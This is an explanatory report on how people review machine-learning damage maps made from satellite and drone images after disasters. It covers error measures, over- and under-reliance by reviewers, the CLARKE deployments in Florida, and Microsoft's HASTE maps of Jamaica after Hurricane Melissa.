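# Human review of automated damage assessment from images: over-trust, under-trust and effective checking

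## Damage maps from images and what their reviewers do

Building damage assessment means judging which buildings a disaster has damaged, and how badly, from overhead photographs taken by satellites, crewed aircraft or drones. Emergency services use the results for damage triage, which is sorting buildings, roads or areas by apparent damage to decide where to look or send help first. For decades people read the photographs by eye, and at the public mapping services they mostly still do. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid damage maps, such as those of the European Union's Copernicus service, as based largely on expert interpretation, which is slow, costly and hard to carry out for several disasters at once.

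Some agencies and research groups therefore first run a classifier, a model that assigns each building, road or image a category such as "no damage" or "destroyed". A reviewer then checks these labels and can change or withhold them.

### From photograph to decision

After a hurricane, a drone photographs a town in overlapping frames, and software stitches the frames into an orthomosaic, one large image with map coordinates. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System*, describe drone flights in Florida after Hurricane Helene in which one pixel covered anything from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres of ground. The coarsest image was one that the field crew had shrunk to send quickly over a poor wireless connection. When the group later ran the same model on the full-resolution image of the same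 place, 82.6% of the building labels changed. The study did not measure accuracy, but where two labels for one building disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

The image is then aligned with building footprints, the mapped outlines to which damage labels attach. The outlines date from before the disaster, since a collapsed house may leave nothing to trace. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) starts from a national layer called USA Structures. Its analysts combine that layer with satellite and aerial imagery and first responders' reports, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *deep learning underlies geographic dataset used hurricane response*. Outlines are often misaligned with the images, so the classifier can end up assessing a lawn or the neighbour's roof. At the Florida site with the shrunken file, Manzini and colleagues realigned 46 outlines by hand, which changed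 39.1% of the labels.

Next, the classifier produces one label per building. Many models work pixel by pixel, so software averages the category probabilities inside each building's outline and picks the category with the highest average.

A reviewer may then examine every building, only the flagged ones, or a random selection, or may judge the map as a whole. The Florida group judged the whole map when it declared the labels from the shrunken file invalid and withheld them. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, FEMA's model categorised more than one million structures after Hurricane Ian and reduced the number that needed human review. This means people reviewed some of the structures and accepted the model's labels for the rest.

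The last step is release, which is supposed to happen quickly. FEMA's *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs* states the aim of understanding a disaster's full extent within 72 hours. The agency uses such assessments to speed up emergency assistance to survivors, according to *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response*, by the trade outlet GovCIO Media & Research. The file format affects who can use the labels and whether they can check them. The Florida group first sent map files that needed specialist software, and the one mapping specialist at the emergency operations centre soon could not keep up. At the managers' request, the group added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. These made the labels usable, but the spreadsheet rows had no images beside them. Gholami, Robinson and colleagues argue in *On the Deployment of Post-Disaster Building Damage Assessment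 Tools using Satellite Imagery* that predictions without the imagery are not useful in a response, because people need it to interpret the predictions and judge their quality. A manager who works from the spreadsheet alone depends on whatever review took place earlier.

*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a report on Microsoft's damage-mapping platform, calls the platform's maps "prioritization aids". They do not replace a site visit, because damage inside a building with an intact roof is not visible from above.

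### The Joint Damage Scale and xBD

Most current research classifiers learn from xBD, a public dataset of satellite images from 19 disasters. To build it, Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) paired images from before and after each disaster. Annotators outlined buildings on the earlier image, laid the outlines over the later one and gave each building a level on the Joint Damage Scale. The group had devised this scale with advice from NASA, FEMA, California's fire service and the California Air National Guard.

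| Level | What an annotator looks for |
|---|---|
| 0, no damage | No trace of water, burning, or structural or roof damage |
| 1, minor damage | Partial burning, water around the building, a volcanic flow nearby, missing roof elements or visible cracks |
| 2, major damage | Part of a wall or roof has collapsed, a volcanic flow is encroaching, or water or mud surrounds the building |
| 3, destroyed | Scorched, fully collapsed, partly or wholly under water or mud, or gone |

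The flood criteria for levels 1 and 2 are nearly the same. Water around a building counts as minor damage, while a building surrounded by water or mud counts as major damage. A classifier and a careful reviewer could therefore disagree without either misreading the image. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their general wording introduces some label noise, and they do not present the scale as authoritative. They chose four levels as a compromise between usefulness and annotation effort. Many analysis centres had recorded only "damaged" or "undamaged" because they lacked staff time.

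Other scales divide the range of damage differently. Copernicus uses "no damage", "possibly damaged", "damaged" and "destroyed", and Cioppa and colleagues object that "possibly damaged" describes the analyst's uncertainty rather than the building's physical state. The two scales have four steps each, but one cannot be converted into the other.

Classifiers and reviewers are both scored against reference labels, which are judgements treated as correct. These labels can come from an expert's reading of an image or from a visit to the site. In the xBD dataset, they come from images. Experts from the Air National Guard, NASA and FEMA rechecked random samples of the xBD annotations and found about 2–3% mislabelled. A random set of labels that a person checks to estimate the error rate of the whole is called an audit sample.

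### Counting the classifier's errors

An invented example illustrates the usual measures. A storm hits a town of 1,000 buildings and damages 100 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier uses only two labels, damaged and intact. It flags 80 of the damaged buildings and misses the other 20. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 intact buildings and clears the remaining 855.

The 45 intact structures labelled damaged are false alarms, or false positives. The 20 damaged structures labelled intact are missed damage, or false negatives.

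| Measure | Meaning | In the invented town |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all structures that are truly damaged | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Recall (or sensitivity) | Share of truly damaged structures that the classifier flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of intact structures that it leaves unflagged | 855 of 900, or 95% |
| Precision | Share of flagged structures that are truly damaged | 80 of 125, or 64% |

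If a reviewer opens only the 125 flagged buildings to save time, a perfect review removes all 45 false alarms and raises precision to 100%. Recall stays at 80%, because 20 of the 875 unopened buildings, about one in 44, are damaged but were not flagged.

The mix of false alarms and missed damage depends on the base rate, even when the classifier's recall and specificity stay the same. If 10 buildings in the town are damaged, the classifier correctly flags 8 and raises about 50 false alarms, so most flags are wrong. If 620 are damaged, 96% of flags are right, but the classifier misses 124 damaged buildings, which make up a quarter of the buildings marked intact. Real base rates span about that range. In xBD, roughly 24% of the classified buildings have some damage. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, the figure was 7% of the 2,496 buildings scored in *Neighbourhood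 shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026). Robinson and colleagues estimate 62% of the larger buildings in Black River, Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa.

A recall of 80% may also be too high. Outside researchers compared Microsoft's 2023 Turkey map with ground truth for health facilities and found a recall (sensitivity) of 43%. The specificity was 94%, close to the invented figure.

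### Why past disasters are a poor guide

A developer can measure recall and precision on old events before a disaster, but the results may not hold for the new one. In 2022, Gholami and colleagues trained a model on xBD in several ways and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low. When they split image tiles at random, so that tiles from the same disaster could appear in both training and testing, the model scored 0.60 on damage. It scored 0.56 when they withheld the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, from training and tested on it alone, and 0.06 when they did the same with the Nepal floods.

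That last number slightly overstates the collapse because it is a harmonic mean across the four damage levels, which the lowest score dominates. The model still failed, with F1 falling from 0.89 to 0.42 for undamaged buildings and from 0.73 to 0.02 for destroyed ones. Gholami and colleagues suggest that geography explains this, since most of the training disasters happened in North and Central America. The training data included two other American tornadoes similar to Joplin's, but no disaster that similar to Nepal's. Training the damage part of the model on floods alone raised the Nepal score only to 0.14.

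The model was deliberately small and fast, and methods have advanced since. But Cioppa and colleagues still list unseen events and regions as an open difficulty in 2026, and Robinson and colleagues train a new model on each new disaster to avoid it.

Guo and colleagues found a more specific weakness that matters a good deal for reviewers. Because damage clusters, a model can score well by relying on a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. They tested nine models on xBD. All nine were right 94–96% of the time on buildings whose neighbours mostly shared their damage level, but they missed between a third and a half of damaged buildings with mostly intact neighbours. To test whether the surroundings caused the errors, the group cut buildings out of one image and pasted them, pixels unchanged, onto vacant ground in another. Excluding floods, the models classified intact buildings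 moved among heavily damaged ones as damaged in 73–87% of cases. They classified damaged buildings moved among intact ones as damaged in only 11–23%.

The pasted scenes are artificial, and the shortcut is not the only reason models miss isolated destroyed buildings. A model given only the building and a thin rim around it was almost unaffected by the pasting test but still missed 38–46% of real isolated destroyed buildings, perhaps because it had been trained on few of them. For floods, using the surroundings is legitimate, because the Joint Damage Scale makes surrounding water part of the label.

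Excluding floods, only 10% of damaged buildings in the xBD benchmark stand in mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in İslahiye. A model's score on xBD is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a town with scattered damage. The damaged buildings it misses there are in streets that look intact on the map, so a reviewer who follows the map's flags has no reason to check them.

### Trust and reliance

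Whether the reviewer corrects such errors depends on what they do with each label, which is separate from what they think of the classifier. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. Over-trust and under-trust mean believing a system more, or less, than its accuracy warrants. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong label, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Cases of over-reliance and under-reliance can be counted if reference labels are available.

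A reviewer's trust in the classifier does not always match how much they rely on it. A reviewer with little faith in it may still approve its labels because the map is due in an hour. Another may speak highly of it because it tends to agree with them. According to the evidence in the review, trust questionnaires do not measure whether people accept the right labels and reject the wrong ones.

Two tendencies, automation bias and algorithm aversion, could help explain the counts. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that one would accept from a person, or to reject it after seeing the system err. A count alone doesn't establish either one. Suppose a wall has collapsed on the side of a house facing away from the camera, the classifier marks the house intact, and the reviewer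 studies the image carefully and agrees. That is over-reliance by the definition above, but the reviewer would have made the same mistake without the label.

Experimenters can separate these cases by asking for the person's own judgement first, then showing the advice, then recording the final decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments did so. Some researchers count only the decisions where the first judgement and the advice differed, because the advice could not have changed the others. A reviewer who sees the coloured label and the building together leaves no record of a first judgement, so a count from ordinary map review mixes over-dependence on the classifier with difficulty in reading the image. Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, commonly crowd workers, and none of the main task groups in the review is disaster mapping.

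### What a reviewer does to the thousand buildings

This time, the reviewer in the invented town opens all 1,000 of the classifier's labels, of which 65 are wrong and 935 are right. The reviewer accepts 30 of the wrong labels, an over-reliance rate of 46%, and corrects the other 35. The reviewer also rejects 47 of the right labels, an under-reliance rate of 5%.

The finished map has 30 + 47 = 77 errors. The classifier alone made 65.

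The 5% applies to about 14 times as many labels as the 46% does: 935 against 65. Write *W* for the number of wrong labels, *R* for the number of right ones, *o* for the over-reliance rate and *u* for the under-reliance rate. Review reduces the error count only if

(1 − *o*) × *W* > *u* × *R*.

The left side is the number of errors the reviewer fixes, and the right side is the number the reviewer adds. For this town, with over-reliance at 46%, the reviewer has to keep under-reliance below about 3.7% to improve the map. Even a reviewer who caught all 65 errors would make the map worse by wrongly rejecting more than 7% of the correct labels.

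The same reviewer could improve the results of a weaker classifier. If 200 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, a reviewer working at the same rates would leave about 92 errors uncorrected and add about 40, reducing the total from 200 to 132. A reviewer's record on one disaster therefore does not transfer to another where the classifier does better or worse, and the drop from 0.56 to 0.06 between Joplin and Nepal suggests how large that difference can be.

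Errors in the reference labels also make the effect of review hard to measure. In the invented town, review changed the total by 12 buildings in 1,000. If reference labels are wrong as often as the experts found in xBD, 20 to 30 of the 1,000 are doubtful, enough to hide or reverse that change.

The total of 77 counts all errors equally, but responders would not. Suppose the reviewer is anxious about leaving people behind, finds all 20 missed buildings, removes 15 false alarms, and makes all 47 mistaken changes by marking intact buildings as damaged. The map then has 77 false alarms and no missed damage. Now suppose the reviewer is sceptical of flags, removes 35 false alarms, finds none of the missed buildings, and wrongly clears 47 damaged ones. The map then has 10 false alarms and 67 missed buildings. Over-reliance is 46% and under-reliance 5% in both cases, but recall is 100% in the first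 and 33% in the second.

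## Drone damage maps in Florida: review by a data manager

A research group at Texas A&M University built CLARKE (Computer vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices), the classifier for buildings and roads that produced the Florida drone maps. The group has published accounts of CLARKE's use at two hurricanes and in one large exercise. Members of the group also reviewed the labels in all three settings.

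### The 2024 hurricanes

Hurricane Debby struck Florida in August 2024 as a Category 1 storm, and Helene struck in September as a Category 4. A state drone task force flew over rural residential areas after each storm. The agencies in charge chose the flights for their own purposes, and the Texas group ran CLARKE on the three orthomosaics it received. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that CLARKE labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing. Members of the team inspected all of the output by hand before any of it went to emergency managers.

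The 415 buildings are those CLARKE labelled, but responders did not receive all the labels. The paper gives the volume of imagery for Helene as 7.025 gigabytes, which is exactly the sum for Mayo and Dekle Beach. The total therefore evidently includes Dekle Beach, whose labels the team withheld.

The reviewers had reason to expect errors. Before the deployments, the group had trained CLARKE on drone images from six disasters and tested it on 4,092 buildings from four others. The test used five categories, which were the four levels of the Joint Damage Scale and "un-classified". CLARKE's macro F1 was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random labels. Macro F1 is the average of each category's F1 score, so a rare category such as "destroyed" counts as much as a common one.

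The group also ran CLARKE on photographs from a crewed aircraft over Tioga County, Pennsylvania, where the remnants of Debby had caused floods. CLARKE did poorly there, which the group attributes mainly to the terrain, since the training images showed no mountains.

### Eight steps from flight to emergency manager

The group later turned its improvised procedure into a fixed workflow and taught it to drone crews at the Catastrophic Unmanned Remote Sensing Exercise (CURSE), which Florida State University ran on 19 May 2026. Twenty agencies and non-governmental organisations in Florida and Missouri took part. They flew drones in their own areas and sent the imagery to a central cell in Tallahassee, as they would in a real disaster. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26 Exercise* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight steps.

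In steps 1 to 3, the crew surveys the area, photographs it from directly above and stitches the photographs into an orthomosaic on a laptop. In step 4, the crew uploads the orthomosaic to a data manager or carries it to the nearest base on a storage drive.

The data manager, who at CURSE was one of the paper's authors, does the remaining steps. In step 5, the data manager runs the classifier on the image, together with building outlines from Microsoft and road lines from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. In step 6, the data manager packages the labels as map files, pictures, spreadsheets of addresses and maps of road conditions. The data manager then checks whether the results are correct in step 7, and in step 8 sends them to a shared store that potentially anyone in the incident command can open.

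Manzini and colleagues give two reasons for the check at step 7. First, position errors in the drone image and in the public maps can leave an outline or a road line beside the object it belongs to. CLARKE does not correct this, but the data manager can move the lines by hand. Second, the images may show a place or a kind of disaster unlike anything in the classifier's training images. Either problem can spoil all or much of a map. The group insists that the check takes more than a casual glance and needs someone skilled in machine learning. They do not specify an audit sample, or an error rate above which the data manager should withhold a map.

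The data manager works from the files alone, without knowing which drone took the pictures or how the crew flew it. The crews, the data manager and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact with one another, so a crew that shrinks an image to send it over a weak connection may never tell the data manager, who has to judge the labels. The emergency managers receive a finished product that they expect to be correct, and they have no way of knowing if it is not.

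The group has not published how long the check takes. Computing the building and road labels at CURSE took 3.5 minutes on average, and uploading an orthomosaic took roughly an hour with the mobile networks intact. At Debby and Helene, images arrived about a day after the news that a crew had collected them. Even a slow review might add little to that delay.

### The catch at Dekle Beach

The image whose labels the group withheld after Helene showed Dekle Beach, a coastal settlement. A crew photographed it on 28 September 2024 and reduced the image to about 15 megabytes, while the image of Mayo from the day before was 7 gigabytes. Each pixel in the Dekle Beach image covers 25.3 centimetres, so a roof tile 30 centimetres wide spans barely more than one pixel, compared with about 18 in the Mayo image. CLARKE had been trained on drone images with pixels of roughly 2 to 13 centimetres.

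Manzini and colleagues attribute the failure to the resolution, but they do not say which feature of the output convinced them it was invalid or what rule they applied.

They could test the decision only after the field crews had packed up and the full-resolution image had arrived. The labels then changed in 82.6% of cases, which is consistent with 38 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the group corrected. Two lists of labels drawn at random from five equally common categories would differ in 80% of cases. The comparison is rough because real damage categories are not equally common, but it suggests that the labels from the small image captured little of the information in the sharper one.

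Nobody checked either set of labels against the actual damage on the ground, but the decision to withhold labels looks sound. If the sharper labels were broadly correct, the team withheld about eight usable labels and 38 bad ones. Emergency managers lost little else, because the crew had sent them the small photograph anyway.

The misalignment of the outlines varied across the image, so the team made 13 separate adjustments rather than shifting every outline by the same distance. To measure the effect, it ran CLARKE on the full-resolution image twice, once with the original outlines and once with the corrected ones. The two runs gave different results for 39.1% of the labels, which is consistent with 18 out of 46.

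In the deployment paper, Manzini and colleagues restate this figure as a loss of performance of at least 39.1%. This overstates the effect, because a label can change from one wrong category to another without reducing performance. Their test on four unseen disasters, where reference labels did exist, found a much smaller effect. Macro F1 was 0.554 with aligned outlines and 0.524 with unaligned ones, a drop of about 5%. This is a better guide to the average loss, because the Dekle Beach figure comes from a single small site where the misalignment was bad enough for the team to correct it by hand. That figure does show how far labels can shift when outlines are badly placed.

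### Why single wrong labels are harder to find

A reviewer can detect either of these failures without judging individual houses. The image file records the pixel size, and a badly shrunken picture looks blurred. Misplaced outlines lie across lawns and driveways. The overall mix of labels can also reveal a failure, because a reviewer with some experience of hurricanes will suspect a map that labels most of a town "destroyed" after a weak storm.

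None of this helps with an isolated error. Suppose CLARKE marks a house with a torn roof as undamaged. The image is sharp, the outline fits the roof, and the label matches those of the houses on either side. The reviewer can find the mistake only by looking at that roof and judging it independently, and nothing on the map distinguishes it from several hundred others. Guo and colleagues also found that classifiers of satellite images most often miss damaged buildings with intact neighbours.

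Reviewers cannot spot missed damage from the totals either. At CURSE, 31 of 320 buildings, or 9.7%, had some damage. If a classifier missed ten of them and made no other mistake, its map would show 6.6% damaged, and a reviewer who did not know the true figure would have no reason to doubt it.

The team at Dekle Beach recognised that a map had failed as a whole. Finding one wrong label among 50 right ones takes a building-by-building search, and a reviewer could be good at the first task but poor at the second. The team's success is therefore weak evidence of how well the same people would find scattered errors on a map that was mostly right.

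Software could in principle direct the reviewer to doubtful labels. At Debby, the group supplied bar charts of the classifier's confidence for each damage label, but the charts covered the whole map, so a reviewer could not use them to find particular houses with doubtful labels. The group wants CLARKE to flag unfamiliar situations automatically, but this was still future work in 2026.

### Roads at the 2026 exercise

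CURSE gave the group nine orthomosaics from seven crews, showing 320 buildings and about 50 kilometres of road. No disaster had happened, so nearly everything in the images was intact. After inspecting the images by eye, the group estimated that about 5% of the road length should count as damaged, mostly stretches under construction or hidden by vegetation.

CLARKE labelled 35.3% of the road length, about 18 kilometres, as damaged. The share ranged from 10.5% at a Missouri site to 84.7% at a Florida site with a quarter of a kilometre of road, most of it marked "total damage". The largest urban site, with 149 buildings and almost 23 kilometres of road, accounted for nearly two thirds of the flagged length. Only about 2.5 kilometres were damaged across all sites, so even if CLARKE found every damaged stretch, roughly six out of every seven flagged kilometres were false alarms.

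Manzini and colleagues regard misalignment as the main cause. The road classifier was trained on images in which the mapped line ran down the middle of the road. On a divided road, the public map's line may run along the planted strip between the carriageways, and CLARKE then assesses the strip. Shadows, and apparently dark tar, also led it to mark intact surfaces as damaged. The training images did little to prevent this, because crews normally fly where they expect damage, and every orthomosaic in the dataset showed some. The group did not tabulate the errors and concluded that the road classifier is not ready for operational use.

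CURSE was an easier test for a reviewer than a real storm would be. A reviewer could easily have rejected these maps because everyone knew it was an ordinary day in May. After a Category 4 hurricane, a reviewer could believe that fallen trees had blocked a third of the roads. To reject the maps, they would have to notice that the lines run beside the roads or that the "damage" follows the shadows.

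The poor result was partly foreseeable. An earlier version of the road classifier, used at Debby and Helene, sorted roads into clear, partial damage and total damage. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports how it performed on four other disasters. With correctly aligned road lines, F1 was 0.912 for clear roads, 0.263 for total damage and 0.005 for partial damage, where random labels scored 0.107. The researchers still judged the classifier useful in the first hours after a storm, when responders have hardly any other information, and practitioners told them they would tolerate more errors in a map that arrived earlier.

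### What a micro F1 of 0.834 means

The building classifier did better at CURSE, at least on its headline score, a micro F1 of 0.834. To calculate micro F1, one adds up the correct labels, false positives and false negatives over all categories and works out a single F1 from the totals. When every building has exactly one true category and receives exactly one label, this simplifies. A house that is undamaged but gets the label "minor damage" is a false positive for "minor damage" and a false negative for "no damage". Each wrong label therefore adds one to both totals, and

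micro F1 = 2 × *right* / (2 × *right* + *wrong* + *wrong*) = *right* / (*right* + *wrong*).

This is simply the share of buildings with the correct label. For 320 buildings, 0.834 corresponds to 267 right and 53 wrong.

A map that labeled every building "no damage" would have scored 0.903, higher than CLARKE's map, because only 31 of the 320 buildings were damaged. This assumes that the reference label for the other 289 was "no damage". If the group had labeled some of them "un-classified", the score would be lower, but it would take 22 such buildings to bring it down to CLARKE's level.

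A blank map is useless for damage triage, since its recall is zero. The comparison is better evidence about the measure than about the classifier, because when nine out of ten buildings are intact, micro F1 mostly reflects how often a classifier labels intact buildings correctly. The blank map would score only about 0.19 on macro F1, averaged over five categories. But the group could not sensibly use macro F1 at CURSE, because the exercise did not contain the full range of damage.

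The score also doesn't show which mistakes CLARKE made. On the same assumption, at least 22 of the 53 errors were on intact buildings, because only 31 buildings were damaged. The other 31 errors could range from all being on intact buildings to covering every damaged building, a difference that would matter greatly to a responder.

Some of the errors may be fairly harmless. Manzini and colleagues describe a long, narrow factory with no obvious damage that CLARKE labelled "un-classified", possibly because the training data contained few large buildings. It gave the same label to buildings photographed in long morning or evening shadows. A reviewer can filter for "un-classified" and check each case, but no such filter picks out the buildings confidently and wrongly labelled "no damage". The public map also had a single outline for an apartment complex, so the complex got one label regardless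 of how the damage was distributed. The group rightly counts that as an error in the outline data.

The paper calls the building classifier mature and says it should perform well in new places, partly because the two Missouri sites revealed no obvious or persistent failure. That result is encouraging after Pennsylvania, and the classifier achieved it without manual realignment. But hardly any of the buildings in either state were damaged, so a classifier that does well on intact buildings in Missouri could still fail to recognise tornado damage there. The group writes that exercises test the workflow well but are weak tests of a classifier on the kinds of damage seen so far, which is the safer reading of its results.

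### Flagged roads and ignored "clear" labels

People who use the maps can also catch errors after the data manager's review. After Debby and Helene, Manzini and colleagues talked to practitioners who had used the road maps. When the map marked a road as damaged, the practitioners inspected it immediately to see whether the damage would stop their vehicles or affect their route. They largely ignored the labels for clear roads because there were so many. They also found false alarms far easier to tolerate than missed damage.

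These remarks come from conversations, and the group did not count how many labels of either kind people inspected. They are still consistent with the example of the invented town, where a reviewer who opened only the flagged buildings could remove false alarms but never find missed damage. Nobody had told the Florida practitioners to check this way. They did so because only flagged buildings gave them something to do.

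The habit leaves the less tolerable errors unchecked. If CLARKE wrongly marks a road as blocked, someone makes an unnecessary trip to check it, but a road wrongly marked as clear may go uncorrected until a truck reaches the obstruction. The harm depends on what "ignored" meant in practice. A driver who disregarded the clear labels and watched the road as usual would be no worse off than without a map. A dispatcher who chose a route because nothing on it was flagged would be relying on unchecked labels. The paper does not report which was more common.

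Reviewers might stop inspecting every flag if they were given a map like those from CURSE, where most flags were wrong. Practitioners already distrusted the output when the road lines did not match the roads in the image, which was sensible because misalignment does produce wrong labels. But misalignment is the same kind of clue that shows a whole map is bad, and looking for it would not help anyone find a blocked road on a well-aligned map.

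By 2025 the group had trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. The training covered, among other things, the system's limits and the direction in which it tends to err. Accuracy figures might have made users more cautious, but Manzini and colleagues were surprised that only one question concerned how the model had performed in evaluation. The trainees mainly wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing procedures. That is reasonable if someone else guarantees the labels, and it makes the check at step 7 more important.

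### Developers as reviewers

In each of these cases, the people who checked CLARKE's labels had also built it. They knew what image resolution the classifier had been trained on and how it behaves when building outlines are misaligned. Many emergency offices have nobody with that knowledge, and the person who noticed the failure at Dekle Beach may have needed it. But developers have an interest in their system's success, and at CURSE the group also supplied the reference labels used to score the classifier. Nothing suggests that the group favoured CLARKE, and it judged the road classifier harshly. Still, an outside reviewer might have drawn the line between minor and no damage differently, and with only 31 damaged buildings, a few such differences would affect the scores.

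None of the group's four papers reports how many wrong labels the review caught, how many it missed, or how many right labels it changed, so the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance among CLARKE's reviewers are unknown. The record contains only one withheld map, some realigned outlines and the statement that team members inspected everything. The CURSE paper scores the classifier's own labels and does not report what the data manager changed at step 7. The group also acknowledges that it has not yet meaningfully measured the system's effect on disaster response.

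The group did count corrections in a different review. To create training data for the road classifier, 130 annotators, most of them not experts, labelled roads in drone images. Individual reviewers then inspected every image tile and rejected 9.7% of them, which they or the annotators corrected. Finally, a committee with field experience looked over the assembled maps, made spot checks, and changed the labels on another 78.5 kilometres, or 12% of the road length. Some of the changes may reflect differences of opinion, and reviewers may treat a classifier's output differently from human labels. Still, the committee made its changes after every tile had already been reviewed, so a single data manager working under time pressure may also miss errors.

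Manzini and colleagues call manual oversight by the research team unsustainable, because team members may not be available in future disasters. They want to package the system so that others can run it without them. But they also describe human oversight as the only practical safeguard for now, and the CURSE paper adds that releasing labels without it could make developers legally liable. Someone outside the group will therefore have to take over the data manager's job. That person will have the published workflow's list of known failures, but no measured standard to meet.

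Interest in the system is growing. Texas A&M (2026) announced in November that 125 emergency responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico had trained on CLARKE. Of the 21 people who answered a survey after the earlier course, however, only nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, while eleven said "maybe" and one said no. Texas A&M also presents road analysis as a way for crews to find routes around damage, although in the exercise six months earlier the road classifier flagged about seven times too much road.

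## Microsoft's HASTE maps: review by labelling and sampling

The Florida data manager received labels from a classifier trained on other storms. At Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, an analyst first marks examples of damaged and intact buildings on the new satellite image, and software then trains a model on that image alone. The analyst then labels a separate sample of buildings to estimate how often the model is wrong. The lab does this work on HASTE (High-speed Assessment and Satellite Tracking for Emergencies), a platform that runs in a web browser and needs no programming. Robinson and colleagues count 31 disasters since early 2023 in which the lab used HASTE or the procedures that preceded it.

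Checking a sample of buildings gives an estimate of the map's error rates but corrects few of the errors. An analyst who checks 250 buildings on a map of 50,000 leaves any mistakes among the other 49,750 in place. Responders get a map with estimated error rates and have to decide which labels to doubt.

### Two ways to train on one scene

In the first method, the analyst draws shapes around patches of background, intact building and damaged building. The model learns from those patches and assigns one of the three classes to every pixel in the scene. For each building footprint, HASTE then calculates

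damage fraction = *pixels inside the outline that the model classes as damaged* / *all valid pixels inside the outline*.

Someone still has to choose the fraction at which a building counts as damaged. One round of labelling, training and inspection takes one to two hours, so an analyst can do several. If the model keeps flagging an intact district, the analyst can draw a rough line around it, and the next round of training penalises any damage predicted inside that line.

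In the second method, a general-purpose vision model converts each building's pixels into a list of numbers. The analyst marks some buildings as damaged or intact, and a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) uses those examples to score all the others within seconds. It can start from three labelled buildings. On xBD, with a few dozen labels per disaster, the best versions gave a random damaged building a higher damage score than a random intact one 84% of the time. A conventional network trained on every available label did so 88% of the time. Robinson and colleagues call these tests preliminary and have not run matching ones for the first method, which produced the maps of Jamaica, Madagascar and Venezuela discussed below.

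Training on the new scene avoids the kind of collapse in performance that Gholami and colleagues saw in Nepal. But it also builds the analyst's interpretation of the image into the model, so if the analyst mistakes rusty roofs for damaged ones, the map will label rusty roofs as damaged.

### The validation report

To check the map, the analyst draws a sample of buildings and labels them by eye. HASTE compares these labels with the model's and reports precision, recall, the number of each kind of error, and how precision and recall would change at other thresholds. It also estimates how many buildings in the whole scene are damaged, with a 95% confidence interval.

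That estimate can differ a good deal from the number of flags. In the invented town, the classifier raised 125 flags with 64% precision and 80% recall. Multiplying by precision leaves only the correct flags, and dividing by recall adds the damage that the classifier missed:

125 × 0.64 / 0.80 = 100 damaged buildings.

A sample gives only approximate precision and recall, so the total needs an interval. HASTE narrows the interval when the sample covers a large part of the scene, because only the unchecked buildings are uncertain. This correction shrinks the interval by about 10% for a sample of 250 buildings out of 1,347, but makes almost no difference for 250 out of 50,000.

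Buildings under cloud get the label "unknown", as do those whose outlines and image do not line up well enough to judge.

The scores also depend on how the analyst labels the sample. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier procedure in which analysts labelled the sample before any model existed, so no prediction could influence them. They then retrained the model until it scored acceptably on that same sample. Stopping when the score looks good makes the final score too high, though probably only slightly if there are few rounds. Testing the final model on a fresh sample would remove this bias.

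HASTE's second method may carry a different risk, which is that over-reliance on the model inflates its measured precision and recall. As the analyst labels, the screen colours every building in view red or green according to the model's current prediction. The HASTE report does not specify whether the colours disappear during validation. If they stay, an analyst who tends to go along with them will agree with the model too often, and the figures that responders use to decide how far to trust the map will be too high.

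### Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab mapped four areas covering about 2,300 square kilometres, using satellite images of Black River and Montego Bay and aerial photographs of the parishes of St. Elizabeth and Westmoreland. According to the catalogue record for the lab's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025), the images were taken between 29 October and 2 November. Robinson and colleagues give sample-based scores for three of the areas. The last three columns below are calculated from those scores, and the final column also uses the lab's estimates of the share of buildings damaged (62% in Black River and 49% in Montego Bay).

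| Area | Recall | Precision | Flags that are wrong | Damaged buildings without a flag | Unflagged buildings that are damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | 96% | 82% | 18% | 4% | about 9% |
| Montego Bay | 86% | 71% | 29% | 14% | about 17% |
| St. Elizabeth | 76% | 91% | 9% | 24% | share damaged not given |

In Black River, a team that visits every flagged building will find nearly all the visible damage, but more than one visit in six will be to an intact building. Reviewers there should doubt the flags more than the clear labels. In Montego Bay neither label is reliable, since nearly three flags in ten are wrong and about one unflagged building in six is damaged. In St. Elizabeth the flags are mostly right, but almost a quarter of the damaged buildings are not flagged. Reviewers used to Black River should therefore doubt the clear labels more here, and a team with time to spare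 should search the streets that look clear on the map.

Precision and recall also affect estimates of total damage. If 62% of the Black River buildings were damaged, a model with 96% recall and 82% precision must have flagged about 73% of them. Direct Relief (2025), a medical aid organisation, used Microsoft's application and reported that about 76% of structures in the Black River area were damaged, but said cloud made the figure hard to confirm. Direct Relief may have counted flagged buildings, since its figure is close to 73%. If so, it overstated the visible damage by about as much as the model did.

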